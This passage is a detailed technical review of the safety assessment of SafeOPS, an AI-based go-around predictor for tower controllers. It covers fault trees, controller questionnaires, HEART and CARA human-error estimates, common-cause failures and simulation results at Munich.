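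An assessment that only marked existing events would therefore have made the tool look better than it is. Step 5 corrects this, but only for possibilities the analysts think of. The five controllers at the review workshops thought the trees covered all the possibilities. Abate and Humm then asked two controllers who had not taken part. One agreed, but the other answered that in aviation "it is never possible to consider all possibilities" and named some that the trees did not single out.

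One of these was that the tool might change how often controllers give unusual instructions. This controller now takes departures off their planned route, or stops their climb, only when really necessary, but might do so "a little more often" with the tool. Each such instruction could be misunderstood, especially by private pilots flying by visual rules, who may be unsure what to do. The edited mid-air template counts early instructions as a benefit, but it would also need an event for the additional instructions that turn out to be unnecessary.

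The same controller wondered whether telling a crew in advance what to do "in case of" a go-around might influence their decision to make one. If so, the prediction could help cause the go-around. This would be harmless if the crew broke off a doubtful approach, but it could also add an extra go-around and sometimes a conflict with a departure. It would also make the tool hard to evaluate, because a false alert that persuaded a crew to go around would be counted as correct. The precision of about 90% was measured on past approaches whose crews knew nothing of the prediction, so this effect could not show up in it.

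Predictions that change during the approach could create another pathway. The developers had already tested a version that calculated the probability at 8, 6, 4 and 2 nautical miles, but Abate and Humm left these updates out of the risk assessment. With these updates, an alert might appear at 6 miles and vanish at 4, after the controller had held a departure or warned the crew. The controller would have to decide whether the danger had passed or the software had only changed its estimate. An analyst could add this confusion to RBY.1.2 as another kind of misleading information, but only if they knew the display might behave this way.

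## Putting numbers on the modified model

The edited trees show which events a go-around alert could make more or less likely. To find out whether the benefits outweigh the harms, an analyst also needs the probability of each event with and without the tool. SafeOPS could not measure these probabilities because its software was too immature for controllers to use in a realistic simulation. Abate and Humm therefore asked controllers what effects they expected, and proposed a method for air traffic services to turn expert judgement into probabilities.

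### What the controllers expected

Abate and Humm discussed a first version of their analysis at two workshops, on 6 April 2022 at Airport 2 and on 10 May at Airport 1. They report four participants in the main text but five in the appendix. All the participants expected the alerts to make them more aware of the traffic. For the runway, two thought they would have more time to consider a clearance, while others said their monitoring would stay the same.

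Two other controllers provided the ratings by filling in a questionnaire after reading a report on the revised analysis. The questionnaire covered five tasks: managing the runway, separating aircraft, avoiding wake turbulence, avoiding terrain and managing take-offs. For each task, the controllers rated five effects of the alert from 1 to 7. For distraction and misleading effect, 1 meant "not at all". For awareness, available time and support for the task, 3 meant a minor loss, 4 no change, 5 a minor gain and 6 a moderate gain.

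The second controller's questionnaire makes it possible to check part of the summary in the main text.

| Question | Main text, both controllers | Questionnaire, second controller |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction, runway | 2 and 3 | 2 |
| Misleading effect, runway | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| Awareness, separation | 5 | 5 |
| Available time, separation | Moderate increase | 3 (minor reduction) |
| Support, wake turbulence | 5 and 6 | 5 |
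| Support, terrain | 5 and 4 | 5 |

Abate and Humm's description of the ratings for available time does not match the ratings themselves. They write that both controllers expected a moderate increase for separation, but the second controller marked a minor reduction for separation and for the other four tasks. Their discussion of the runway mentions that one controller expected to lose a little time on every task, but their conclusion mentions only a minor or moderate increase.

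They also call this controller's answer partly inconsistent with the same person's distraction rating of only 1 or 2. But the two answers are compatible, because an alert can take time to think about without drawing the controller away from anything more urgent. The first controller made a similar point when commenting on the effort of actively planning for a go-around.

This disagreement matters more than any other in the questionnaire. Abate and Humm marked most of the events in the templates because an early alert should give the controller more time, but one of the two people they asked expected the controller to have less time.

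The summary is also slightly too favourable on terrain. Abate and Humm conclude from the ratings of 5 and 4 that the tool would have no particular effect there, but later write that minor to moderate safety benefits can be expected in all the controllers' functions.

Even an accurate summary of two questionnaires would be weak evidence. Both controllers had read the analysts' account of the likely effects before rating them, and neither had used the tool. Each question also covered correct and false alerts together. The first controller separated the two in a comment, saying that a correct prediction would help with managing time, while a false one "costs me time and capacity without any need". The low ratings for misleading effect are the least reliable, because people who are being misled usually do not know it.

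The ratings do not capture the first controller's main doubts. The seven-point scale measures how well the alert supports a task, so it does not record the concern that the alert will create additional tasks. The first controller expected to give unusual instructions slightly more often and wondered whether an early "in case of" instruction might influence a crew's decision to go around. This controller also called the list of effects incomplete for the runway, separation and take-offs, but accepted it for wake turbulence and terrain. The second controller accepted the list for all five tasks.

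### From judgement to a probability

Abate and Humm next turned to SAFEMODE, a European research project on human factors in aviation and shipping. According to CORDIS's *Assessing risks in aviation, marine transport sectors*, the project aimed to collect data on how people contribute to safety and risk, and to use that data in design. Deep Blue, the Italian company where Abate and Humm worked, coordinated the project. Within SAFEMODE, EUROCONTROL had proposed a procedure that uses the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), a method from 1986.

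Simon French of Manchester Business School writes that analysts began to model human error in the 1960s and at first treated people like any other component in a fault tree. HEART still produces a failure probability for the tree, but adjusts it to the conditions in which the person works. For a go-around tool, the safety team of an air traffic service would proceed as follows:

1. Match the controller's task to one of a short list of generic tasks, which range from an unfamiliar job done at speed to a routine one that the person has practised many times. Each has a nominal error probability.
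2. Identify the conditions that make an error more likely, such as time pressure, fatigue or bad weather. Each has a maximum effect, which is the factor by which it multiplies the error probability at its worst.
3. Judge what proportion of that maximum effect applies in the case at hand.
4. Calculate the human error probability and enter it in the tree, once for current operations and once for operations with the tool.

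The formula for the fourth step is:

human error probability = nominal probability × [(maximum effect − 1) × assessed proportion + 1]

Each further condition multiplies the product by another bracket. If a condition is absent, its proportion is 0 and its bracket equals 1, so the product does not change. If it applies in full, the bracket equals the condition's maximum effect.

*Application of the CARA HRA Tool to Air Traffic Management Safety Cases*, by Gibson and Kirwan, describes Controller Action Reliability Assessment (CARA), a version of HEART for air traffic control. CARA keeps HEART's formula but has its own generic tasks and conditions. SAFEMODE's revision of HEART may use different figures, but CARA's give an idea of their size.

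| Controller's task | Nominal error probability | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to a unique and trusted signal with both sound and display | 0.0004 | None given |
| Give an instruction without a slip of the tongue | 0.002 | 0.001 to 0.003 |
| Solve a conflict of some complexity | 0.01 | None (provisional figure) |
| Respond to a visual change on the display | 0.13 | 0.05 to 0.3 |
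| Solve a complex conflict under time pressure | 0.19 | 0.09 to 0.39 |
| Notice an unexpected change on the radar display | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.5 |

When Gibson and Kirwan had several measurements from experiments and simulations, they took the geometric mean, which suits figures that differ by powers of ten. In other cases they chose a single measurement, used expert judgement or entered a "holding value" until better data arrived. EUROCONTROL was still reviewing the method when they wrote.

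The SafeOPS alert is purely visual, so its nearest match in the table is the visual change on the display, which controllers fail to respond to 13% of the time. At that rate, a tool that predicted 20% of go-arounds would effectively warn the controller of only about 17%. The true figure may well be better, because the example in CARA is a highlighted aircraft that fades, and a new orange symbol is easier to see. A signal with sound has a far lower error probability, but only if controllers trust it, and that trust would take time to build with so few alerts. Controllers had also asked for a display that did not distract them.

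In one of three trials on real safety cases, Gibson and Kirwan found that CARA drew attention to this kind of choice. The analysts had previously relied on general expert judgement, and by using CARA they saw the value of a dedicated audible alarm. They first had to draw simple fault trees, because the original estimates covered tasks that were too broad. The single event for wrong assessment in the original Runway Collision template would probably need to be broken down in the same way.

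Abate and Humm expect the go-around tool to leave most base events unchanged and to weaken the adverse conditions, especially time pressure. In the formula, the nominal probability would stay the same and the assessed proportion would fall. The result depends on which generic task the analyst starts from. Solving a conflict of some complexity has a nominal probability of 0.01, which rises to 0.11 under full time pressure because the maximum effect of that condition in CARA is 11. Solving a complex conflict under time pressure has a nominal probability of 0.19, which already includes time pressure, so the analyst cannot add it again under the rules. If the analyst chose the second task, the calculation would therefore show no benefit from the extra time the alert provides.

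### The effect of being slightly less prepared

Suppose the task is to handle a go-around behind a departure, with an invented nominal error probability of 0.02. The only adverse condition is time pressure, and without an alert its assessed proportion is 0.4. An alert gives the controller time to plan and cuts the proportion to 0.2. The chances of mishandling a go-around are:

- Without an alert: 0.02 × (10 × 0.4 + 1) = 0.10
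- With an alert: 0.02 × (10 × 0.2 + 1) = 0.06
- On average, if the tool predicts 20% of go-arounds: 0.2 × 0.06 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.092

The alert removes 40% of the errors in the go-arounds it predicts, but only 8% of errors overall. The 8% does not depend on the nominal probability, which cancels out of the comparison. This is a strength of the method, because an analyst can be badly wrong about how often controllers make mistakes and still get the direction of the change right.

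Now suppose that controllers come to rely on the tool and prepare a little less when no alert shows. They have more to work out when the go-around comes, so the proportion for time pressure rises from 0.4 to 0.45:

- Without an alert: 0.02 × (10 × 0.45 + 1) = 0.11
- On average: 0.2 × 0.06 + 0.8 × 0.11 = 0.10

The average is back where it started, and the benefit has gone.

A change of only 0.05 cancels the tool's benefit. CARA treats a proportion of 0.05 as a very weak effect, the smallest it allows. A safety team would therefore have to tell 0.40 from 0.45 by judgement alone to know whether the tool helps. The team could not settle a difference that small from the two controllers' assurances about misleading effects, or from the workshop controllers' promise that they would always prepare for a go-around.

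An analyst could also leave time pressure alone and give the loss of readiness its own condition. CARA offers several candidates:

| Condition when no alert shows, at the minimum proportion of 0.05 | Maximum effect | Chance of error without an alert | Average with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.10 | 0.092 |
| Low vigilance | 3 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Shift from planning ahead to reacting | 10 | 0.145 | 0.128 |
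| Trust in the system | No value | – | – |

"Low vigilance" again cancels the benefit exactly. "Shift from planning ahead to reacting" is arguably the best description of a controller who no longer keeps a plan B, and with that condition there are 28% more errors than before the tool was introduced. Trust in the system, the condition that describes the problem most directly, has no maximum effect. Gibson and Kirwan took the effects mainly from other methods, found little support for some of them and advise caution with those.

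With better recall, it would take more complacency to cancel the software's benefit. At Airport 1, where the software predicted 43% of go-arounds, the average in the invented case would fall to 0.083, and the proportion without an alert would have to reach 0.55 to cancel the gain. But Abate and Humm expect that a tool that caught more go-arounds would also make controllers more tempted to treat the absence of an alert as confirmation of a landing. The formula does not show whether the benefit or the temptation would grow faster.

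The second controller's rating for available time has a direct meaning here. If an alert left the controller with less time instead of more, the proportion would rise even in the go-arounds that the tool predicted. If the proportion were 0.45 with an alert and 0.4 without, the average would be 0.102, slightly worse than having no tool.

The same figures help estimate how much the first controller's doubts matter. With 300 go-arounds in 100,000 approaches, a drop in the probability of mishandling one from 0.10 to 0.092 means 2.4 fewer mishandled go-arounds. The tool would give about 67 alerts. If each alert led to one additional instruction to the departure and one to the arrival, the controller would give 134 more instructions and, at CARA's rate for slips of the tongue, get 0.27 of them wrong, which is small compared with the 2.4 mishandled go-arounds prevented. Misunderstandings by crews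 are a bigger concern, especially among the private pilots whom this controller mentioned. If crews misunderstood one in 56 of the additional instructions, the new errors would equal the 2.4 that the tool prevents. Many of them would be less serious than a mishandled go-around, but the comparison shows that the tree should include an event for these errors.

The possible effect of influencing crews is easier to bound. With 90% precision, about 7 of the 67 alerts would be false. Even if all seven crews went around because of what the controller told them, there would be only 7 more go-arounds, and the controller would mishandle about 0.4 of them at an error rate of 0.06.

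### How far to trust the calculation

Gibson and Kirwan's trials used CARA for 27 assessments in the three safety cases. For an aircraft landing guidance system, its results were generally within a factor of ten of earlier results from HEART. Gibson and Kirwan take this as a positive sign but point out that comparing the two methods does not show whether either is reliable.

A factor of ten is large compared with an effect of 8%. The nominal probability cancels when the analyst compares having the tool with not having it, but errors in the maximum effects and assessed proportions do not. The nominal probability also no longer cancels when the analyst adds up different kinds of error, because the tool's total effect depends on how common mishandled go-arounds are compared with, say, wrong runway clearances.

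The formula also multiplies conditions that may overlap. Time pressure at a busy airport comes partly from complex traffic, which CARA lists as a separate condition with a maximum effect of 10. Adding that condition to the invented case at a proportion of 0.4 would raise the error probability from 0.10 to 0.46. If both conditions applied in full, the formula would give 0.02 × 11 × 10 = 2.2, but a probability cannot exceed 1. An analyst has to notice such overlaps and correct for them.

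The harms that SafeOPS added to the trees are harder to quantify than the benefits. Clearing an aircraft to cross the runway because of a false alert is an error of commission, which is a wrong action rather than a failure to act. Gibson and Kirwan say that CARA focuses on general features of controllers' work and less on errors of commission because it relies on observed performance data. EUROCONTROL's *Safety Methods Survey* (2003) had listed such errors among the areas that needed more research. The safety team could therefore find a starting figure for a late or badly worded instruction fairly easily, but would have to guess the chance that a false alert leads to a wrong clearance. Leaving out the harms that could not be quantified would bias the assessment in the tool's favour.

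### Testing a risk model on real accidents

SAFEMODE also tested the structure of its own risk models. They resemble AIM but add an "influence layer", which records the conditions that made each base event more likely, such as tiredness, poor leadership or bad equipment design.

*Using occurrence data to map the elements of a risk model* (MacKinnon, Farag and colleagues, 2022) describes the test of a model for ship collisions in congested waters. Analysts read 40 accident reports from national investigators and matched each contributing factor to a base event. When an accident did not fit, they recorded the mismatch and the project revised the model.

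The analysts found unclear terms, missing base events and wrong gates. A wrong gate can change a result more than a hundredfold. If two inputs have failure probabilities of 0.01 and 0.1, an AND gate gives 0.001 and an OR gate gives 0.109. Estimating the inputs more carefully would not correct this error. Abate and Humm's edited templates contain new events and, for take-offs, a new tree, all of which would need the same kind of test. But there can be no accident reports involving a tool that no controller has used.

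Farag (2022), in *Retrospective application of SAFEMODE risk models to maritime investigation reports*, found that 143 of the same model's 221 base events occurred in at least one of 40 reports. The share was 80% for human failures (135 of 168) and 15% for technical ones (8 of 53). A base event that never occurred may be superfluous or just rare. If the reports were a random sample, an event absent from all 40 could still contribute to up to 7% of such accidents, at the 95% confidence level.

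The test could not provide probabilities. Accident reports describe only the occasions when every barrier failed, so they do not show how often each barrier held. MacKinnon and colleagues had too little access to near-miss reports, and those they could get were often poor. Farag mentions 38 near-miss reports for SAFEMODE's model of runway collisions. Such reports are more useful than accident reports for estimating probabilities because they include what went right.

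Counts of failures in accident reports seem to depend on how analysts read and group the evidence. MacKinnon and colleagues list 10 occurrences of a ship's master or officer making an emergency manoeuvre too late. Farag reports the same failure in 60% of the 40 reports, which would be 24. SAFEMODE tried to address this problem with a common classification of human factors for both industries, which Stroeve, Kirwan and colleagues (2023) present in *SHIELD Human Factors Taxonomy and Database*. They note that existing reports do not always analyse human factors systematically enough for anyone to compare them or extract trends.

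SAFEMODE also surveyed maritime experts who had not worked on the model. Of the 39 respondents, 17 answered every question, and 73% of participants called the fault tree structure too rigid. An analyst might have to choose from the base events already in the model even when none fitted. At a later workshop, participants warned that investigators who used the model while writing a report might also settle for the existing events and miss new hazards. The first SafeOPS controller raised a similar objection, that no list covers every case.

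One of Farag's examples also raises the question of whether barriers fail independently. The car carrier *City of Rotterdam* collided with *Primula Seaways* in the approaches to the Humber in England. It was dark, and the pilot guiding the car carrier was looking through a window 33 degrees off the ship's centreline. The rounded bow gave him no reference point, and he thought the ship was heading in the direction he was looking. The ship's master and third officer should have caught the mistake, but they had left the navigation largely to the pilot. The master of *Primula Seaways* was uneasy but confident that the other ship would turn.

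Farag matched this collision to 34 base events and 83 influences. The master monitored less carefully because he trusted the pilot, so his monitoring was weak when the pilot's lookout failed. A tree could leave out this dependence by showing the lookout and the monitoring as separate barriers, each with its own failure rate.

### When one tool affects several barriers

If two barriers each fail once in 100 times and are independent, they fail together once in 10,000 times (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001). If a tenth of each barrier's failures instead come from a cause that disables both, that cause produces a joint failure with a probability of 0.001. The remaining failures, at 0.009 for each barrier, coincide by chance with a probability of 0.009 × 0.009, or about 0.00008. The total probability of joint failure is about 0.0011, roughly eleven times the figure for independent barriers.

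Reliability engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor (β). For two barriers with the same failure probability p, the approximate formula is:

P(both fail) = βp + [(1 − β)p]²

| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that both barriers fail |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 |
| 1% | 0.0002 |
| 10% | 0.0011 |
| 50% | 0.0050 |

Even a share of 1% doubles the risk. The common cause matters more as the barriers improve, because chance coincidences become rarer much faster than shared failures.

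A go-around tool creates common causes because the controller uses the same alert, or its absence, for several decisions. A controller who takes the absence of an alert to mean that an aircraft will land may send a departure into a tight gap, leave the wake categories unchecked and have no alternative heading in mind. If the aircraft then goes around, the controller will find it harder both to detect the conflict in time and to give a good instruction. Detection and instruction are separate events in the template, and the standard calculation treats them as independent.

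The tool's input data can have a similar effect on several aircraft. The weather report is up to 20 minutes old, so if the wind changes suddenly and crews become more likely to break off their approaches, the software may miss several go-arounds in a row. The controller would face the second go-around before having dealt with the first. Such links can be hard to find in advance. SafeTeam, a research project on automation in aviation, warns that complex models are difficult to explain, which makes hidden failure paths harder to identify.

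Barriers outside the tool's influence, such as a pilot seeing the other aircraft without an alert, still provide a great deal of protection. Links between templates do not distort the expected total number of accidents, because averages add up correctly whether or not the events are related. The problem arises within a template, where two or more barriers must fail before the accident happens.

An analyst can build common causes into the tree in two ways. The first is to take the shared part out of both barriers and draw it as a single event, such as "controller takes the absence of an alert as a landing prediction". The two barriers stay under the AND gate with their remaining independent failures. An OR gate above it combines their joint failure with the shared event, so that either lets the hazard through. If the event also affects other templates, its name should make clear that it is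 the same failure in all of them.

The second way is to calculate the tree separately for go-arounds with and without an alert, then weight the results by how often each case occurs. In the complacency example, the error probability was 0.06 in the 20% of go-arounds with an alert and 0.11 in the rest, for an average of 0.10. Suppose separation is lost only if two such errors both happen, and that the errors are independent within each case. Multiplying the averages gives 0.0100, the same as before the tool was introduced. The separate calculation gives 0.2 × 0.06² + 0.8 × 0.11² = 0.0104. A tool that leaves the average probability of each error unchanged would therefore still raise the probability of both by about 4%. False alerts would need a third calculation, since they occur when no go-around follows.

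This second method captures the dependence that comes from the alert itself, but leaves out differences between controllers, such as how much each of them trusts the tool. The analyst needs a common-cause term to account for these differences, and its size is the hardest number to obtain. The Integrated Risk Picture could only use a guess for its reminder tool. HEART cannot supply the number because it gives a probability for one task at a time, and the SafeOPS questionnaire did not cover it.

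Some common causes also exist without the tool. The same controller already manages the runway, separation and wake turbulence, so tiredness or overload can weaken all three. A fair assessment therefore considers how much the tool changes the shared fraction of failures. Suppose this fraction is 10% today, and the tool halves the failure rate of two barriers from 0.01 to 0.005. If the fraction stays at 10%, the chance that both fail drops by about half, from 0.0011 to 0.0005. If the fraction rises to 21%, the chance returns to 0.0011, even though each barrier fails half as often as before.

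To estimate that change, analysts would have to observe several barriers during the same go-around, with and without the tool. Abate and Humm propose real-time simulations in which controllers handle traffic under both conditions while researchers count how often specific barriers succeed or fail. To estimate the common-cause term, the researchers would also need to record which barriers failed together.

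## Simulating the go-around predictor, 2022 to 2024

Between May and September 2022, SafeOPS ran simplified exercises with controllers instead of the realistic simulations that Abate and Humm had proposed, partly to check what the risk analysis had predicted. *Impact Evaluation of the Developed Decision Support Concept* (Beller, Kurth and colleagues, 2022) reports the results. *Evaluating the Operational Impact of Tactics Enabled by an AI-Based Decision Support* (Beller, Özer and colleagues, 2023) gives a second set of figures for some of the same situations. A study published in 2024 used a different kind of simulation to cover a wider range of conditions.

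### Two aircraft on a television screen

Five tower controllers took part, in four workshops of four hours each. A television in a conference room showed an imitation radar screen with one arriving and one departing aircraft. The controller gave instructions aloud, and an operator entered them into the simulation. The simulated runway was at Munich, which SafeOPS's other reports call Airport 2.

The researchers did not run the prediction software, but decided in advance whether the arriving aircraft would land or go around, and whether an alert would appear 2, 4 or 6 nautical miles from the runway. Each run lasted four to five minutes. At Munich's real rate of 2.85 go-arounds per 1,000 approaches, a controller would have needed about 26 hours of simulation to see one. The drawback of this shortcut was that the controllers knew beforehand whether a go-around was coming.

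The researchers also chose conditions in which the tool should help. Visibility was too poor for controllers to keep aircraft apart by sight. Arrivals came 5 nautical miles apart, with a departure in each gap. The published departure and missed approach routes both turned left soon after the runway and led towards the same radio beacon. The go-around began 0.9 nautical miles from the runway unless the controller ordered it earlier. The controllers picked this point because the departing aircraft has roughly matched the arriving aircraft's speed by then, which brings the two closest together.

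The researchers simulated true and false alerts at each of the three distances, once behind a medium-sized departure and once behind a heavy one, for a total of twelve runs. They compared these with four reference runs without the tool. For each run, they recorded the distance between the aircraft, the number of clearances, instructions and calls the controller had to make, and whether each aircraft landed or departed as planned.

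The reference runs confirmed that the situation is difficult. When the aircraft went around behind a medium departure, the controller, who had expected the go-around, responded correctly by turning it south, keeping the departure flying straight ahead and informing the next controller. The two aircraft still came within 2.1 nautical miles of each other and were at one point at the same height, so they lost the required separation of 3 nautical miles horizontally or 300 metres vertically.

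### Before or after the take-off clearance

At the simulated speed of 135 knots, the arriving aircraft covers a nautical mile in about 27 seconds. The table shows its progress towards the runway.

| Distance from the runway | Time left | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 6 NM | 160 s | Earliest alert; the departure is waiting beside the runway |
| 5 NM | 133 s | The aircraft ahead lands, and the departure can then line up |
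| 4 NM | 107 s | Second alert point; the departure is on the runway |
| 2.7 NM | 72 s | The controller clears the departure for take-off |
| 2 NM | 53 s | Latest alert |
| 0.9 NM | 24 s | The go-around begins, unless the controller has ordered it earlier |

An alert at 4 miles therefore comes 35 seconds before the take-off clearance, and one at 2 miles comes 19 seconds after it. The results here are from the 2023 paper and follow this order closely. "Actions" are the controller's clearances, instructions and coordination with others.

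| Alert | Controller's response | If the aircraft goes around | If it would have landed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Aircraft come within 1.93 NM; 6 actions | Normal landing; 3 actions |
| 2 NM | The same as without an alert | Aircraft come within 2.07 NM; 6 actions | Normal landing; 3 actions |
| 4 NM | Holds the departure on the runway and orders the arrival to go around | More than 1,000 m of vertical separation; 4 actions | Needless go-around; 4 actions |
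| 6 NM | Keeps the departure off the runway and clears the arrival to land | More than 1,000 m of vertical separation; 5 actions; the departure misses its gap | Normal landing; 3 actions; the departure misses its gap |

Until the controller gives the take-off clearance, they can easily prevent the conflict by waiting. Once the departing aircraft is rolling, it will be in the air when the other aircraft goes around, whether or not anyone predicted the go-around.

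SafeOPS had expected a late alert to help too, since the controller could tell the arriving crew in advance about a different missed approach. In the runs with an alert at 2 miles, the controllers instead gave the same instructions as without the tool, and the crew again had to fly a missed approach it had not prepared for. The 2023 paper attributes the small difference in distance to imprecision in the experiment.

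The 35 seconds also depend on the spacing between arrivals. If the arrivals were 6 miles apart and everything else took as long as before, the controller would clear the departure when the next arrival was 3.7 miles out. An alert at 4 miles would then come only 8 seconds before the clearance, leaving the controller very little time to notice it, believe it and change plans. A designer might do better to tie the alert to the expected time of the take-off clearance than to a fixed distance.

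But earlier predictions catch fewer go-arounds. At Munich, the software predicted 34% of them at 2 miles, 21% at 4 miles and 8% at 6 miles, with a precision of about 90% at each distance. Airport 1's apparent advantage also mostly disappeared in the later figures. At 4 miles, the software predicted 25% of the go-arounds there, compared with the 43% that Humm and Abate had reported.

### What a false alert costs

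A false alert at 4 miles turns a landing into a go-around, because the departure is already on the runway and the controller holds it there, so the arrival cannot land. If the false alert comes at 6 miles, the departure is still beside the runway and the arrival can land normally, but the departure has to wait for another gap. A correct alert at 6 miles also makes the departure wait, although it would have taken off on time without the tool.

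The table applies these results to 100,000 approaches at Munich, as if all of them took place in the simulated conditions.

| Alert | Go-arounds predicted | False alerts | Loss of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 NM | 97 | 13 | None |
| 4 NM | 60 | 9 | 9 needless go-arounds |
| 6 NM | 22 | 2 | 24 missed departure gaps |

A needless go-around also delays the aircraft behind. Figuet et al. (2023) studied large European airports and found that the disruption can last up to an hour. Aircraft landing 10 to 25 minutes after the go-around are delayed most, flying 30 to 100 seconds longer than usual, depending on the airport. At 30 landings an hour, seven or eight aircraft would land in those 15 minutes and together spend roughly 4 to 12 extra minutes in the air.

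Beller and colleagues suggested in 2022 that an air traffic service could decide how much capacity it would give up for safety, then work out the precision it needs. At 4 miles, the tool's precision of 87% means it prevents 6.7 conflicts for every needless go-around (0.87 ÷ 0.13). A service that would accept only one needless go-around for every ten conflicts prevented would need a precision of 91%. At 6 miles, better precision would not solve the problem, because the departure loses its gap even when the alert is correct.

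Lukas Beller, who coordinated SafeOPS, says in CORDIS's *Integrating predictive AI into air traffic management workflows* that predictive systems must increase capacity cost-efficiently or improve safety and resilience, "ideally both". In the exercises, the tool improved safety but reduced capacity.

The effect on workload was smaller. For the same go-around without an alert, the 2022 and 2023 publications give totals of 9 and 6 controller actions, but they report the same changes when there is an alert. A correct alert saves two actions at 4 miles and one at 6 miles, while a false alert at 4 miles adds one. Weighted by precision, an alert at 4 miles saves an average of 1.6 actions (2 × 0.87 − 1 × 0.13). The controller is busiest once both aircraft are in the air. The publications give different counts of the actions remaining at that point, but both report fewer than without the tool.

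The tactic at 4 miles makes true and false alerts hard to tell apart afterwards, a side effect that neither publication discusses at length. The controller orders the go-around without waiting to see whether the crew would have made one, so both kinds of alert lead to the same instructions and flight paths. If controllers always followed this tactic, every alert at 4 miles would precede a go-around and the tool would appear to have a precision of 100%. One of the controllers who reviewed the fault trees had worried that an early warning might influence a crew's decision, and under this tactic the controller makes that decision for the crew.

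### Risks that the exercises did not measure

Both publications conclude that false alerts did not make the simulated situations less safe. The measured distances support this, but they cover only part of the risk. The researchers took their safety criteria from four AIM templates, for mid-air collisions and wake encounters on departure and on final approach. They did not use the Runway Collision template, to which Abate and Humm had added the events for misleading predictions. No run included a vehicle or aircraft waiting to cross the runway, so the simulations did not test the crossing example from the risk analysis.

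The 2023 paper counts distances only when both aircraft are in the air. When the controller holds a departure on the runway, the other aircraft continues towards it until its crew hears and follows the instruction to go around. Without the alert, the departure would soon have taken off. The added danger is probably small, because the controller has more than a minute to repeat the instruction. But holding the departure makes safety depend on a radio call that would otherwise have been unnecessary, and the measurements don't include this risk.

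The researchers did not simulate missed go-arounds separately either. They assumed that a go-around without an alert would go exactly as it does today, which is reasonable for controllers who have never worked with the tool. Beller and colleagues acknowledged that controllers might lose skill over time or start to read the absence of an alert as a prediction that the aircraft will land, and that only long-term studies could show this. At 4 miles, 225 of Munich's 285 go-arounds per 100,000 approaches would come without an alert, so the assumption covers most of them.

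The conditions were also unusually favourable to the tool. The controllers estimated that Munich has such poor visibility 20% to 25% of the time. In better weather they would keep the aircraft apart by sight and use the alert only to stay aware of the traffic. If go-arounds were equally likely in both kinds of weather, an alert at 4 miles would change the controller's plan in at most 12 to 15 of the 285 go-arounds. The true number could be higher, since bad weather causes some go-arounds, or lower, since many have no conflicting departure ahead of them. An airport with light traffic, or one where the two routes lead away from each other, would benefit less from the tool.

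The five controllers who took part agreed on a single tactic for each situation, so the results do not show how much controllers differ. Aircraft of the same type all had the same weight and approach speed. The 2023 paper therefore warns against applying its safety findings beyond the simulated case.

### From single runs to probabilities

A computer can vary the weights, speeds and timing thousands of times, but ordinary random runs would rarely produce a loss of separation, so subset simulation reaches one in stages.

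The computer first simulates, say, 1,000 approaches with randomly chosen conditions and ranks them by how close the two aircraft came. It keeps the closest tenth and records the cutoff distance. It then makes small random changes to the conditions in those 100 cases, accepting only new cases in which the aircraft come closer than the cutoff. The closest tenth of this second set provides the starting points for a third, and so on until the aircraft come closer than the separation minimum.

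The probability of the rare event is the product of the shares at each stage:

P(loss of separation) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 given stage 1) × P(loss of separation given stage 2)

In an invented example, one tenth of all approaches bring the aircraft within 5 miles, one tenth of those bring them within 4, and one fifth of those bring them within the minimum of 3. The probability is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002. Estimating a probability of one in a million takes six stages of one tenth each, or about 6,000 runs instead of millions. The stages need not be independent, because each share is taken only from the approaches that reached the previous stage. The method can miss accidents whose early stages look safe, since it discards approaches in which the aircraft stay far apart.

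The 2023 paper set out a plan to replace the controller with a program that carries out the tactics from the workshops. *Subset Simulation Based Operational Risk Assessment of Procedures for Go-Around Handling* (Beller, Özer and colleagues, 2024) compared a new procedure with the current one. It used subset simulation to estimate the risk of separation infringements and traffic alarms over a wider range of conditions than the controllers had been able to cover. It confirmed that the new procedure could avoid infringements by keeping the aircraft further apart when the software predicts a go-around.

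This makes it less likely that the benefit was due to the particular weights and speeds used in the workshops. But the finding applies only once the software has predicted the go-around, and at Munich it predicted only one in five at 4 miles. The finding is also unsurprising, because a departure that stays on the ground until the other aircraft has turned away can hardly come into conflict with it. Cases in which the controller overlooks the alert, hesitates or has already given the clearance are more informative. A program that only executes a tactic does not reproduce these cases unless its designers build them in, as TOPAZ's designers do with their simulated controllers.

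### What the fault trees could use

The results of the exercises matched the experts' views on several points. Controllers held back departures after an alert, as they had said they would in the earlier interviews, and false alerts reduced capacity. Nobody cancelled a take-off when the alert came after the clearance, which supports the reviewers' view that this would be very unlikely. The controllers' instructions also suggest that early alerts help near high ground. With an early alert, the controller turned the arriving aircraft only once it had reached the lowest height at which controllers may normally steer aircraft by radar, whereas without one the controller may have to turn it lower.

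They disagree about false alerts. Abate and Humm expected no harm to separation because the controller could return to the original plan when the aircraft landed. That is possible at 6 miles, although the departure loses its gap, but not at 4 miles. The controllers' ratings of available time are harder to check. Fewer radio calls should save time, but the exercises did not measure the time spent thinking about an alert.

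The largest difference is where the benefit belongs in the tree. Abate and Humm placed it in the events for detecting conflicts and instructing pilots. In the exercises, extra time alone changed nothing at 2 miles. At 4 and 6 miles, the conflict never arose, so there was nothing to detect. The benefit therefore belongs lower in the mid-air template, as a reduction in how often an aircraft on a missed approach conflicts with other traffic. AIM already has a precursor for this, MF11, which the 2022 evaluation used as one of its safety criteria.

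In the simulated conditions, every go-around without an alert led to a conflict, and none with an alert at 4 miles did. With a recall of 21%, the tool would therefore reduce the frequency of the precursor by 21%. In the earlier example, an alert halved the chance of mishandling a go-around, and the benefit disappeared if controllers became less prepared and mishandled the others an eighth more often. If an alert prevents the conflict altogether, they would have to mishandle the others about 27% more often (1 ÷ 0.79 ≈ 1.27). At least in poor visibility and heavy traffic, complacency could therefore increase mishandling by about twice as much before it cancelled the benefit.

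The exercises cannot supply the probabilities of human error. The controllers were watching two aircraft and knew what would happen, so the exercises cannot show how often they would overlook an alert on a normal day. The exercises also did not show how often a controller would take a false alert to mean that the runway will stay free.

Complacency would be hard to measure even in a much better simulation. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 10% and 11%, researchers would need almost 15,000 go-arounds without an alert in each condition. At five minutes each, this is more than 1,200 hours of simulation with the tool and as many without it. Detecting a difference between 10% and 20% would take about 200 go-arounds in each condition.

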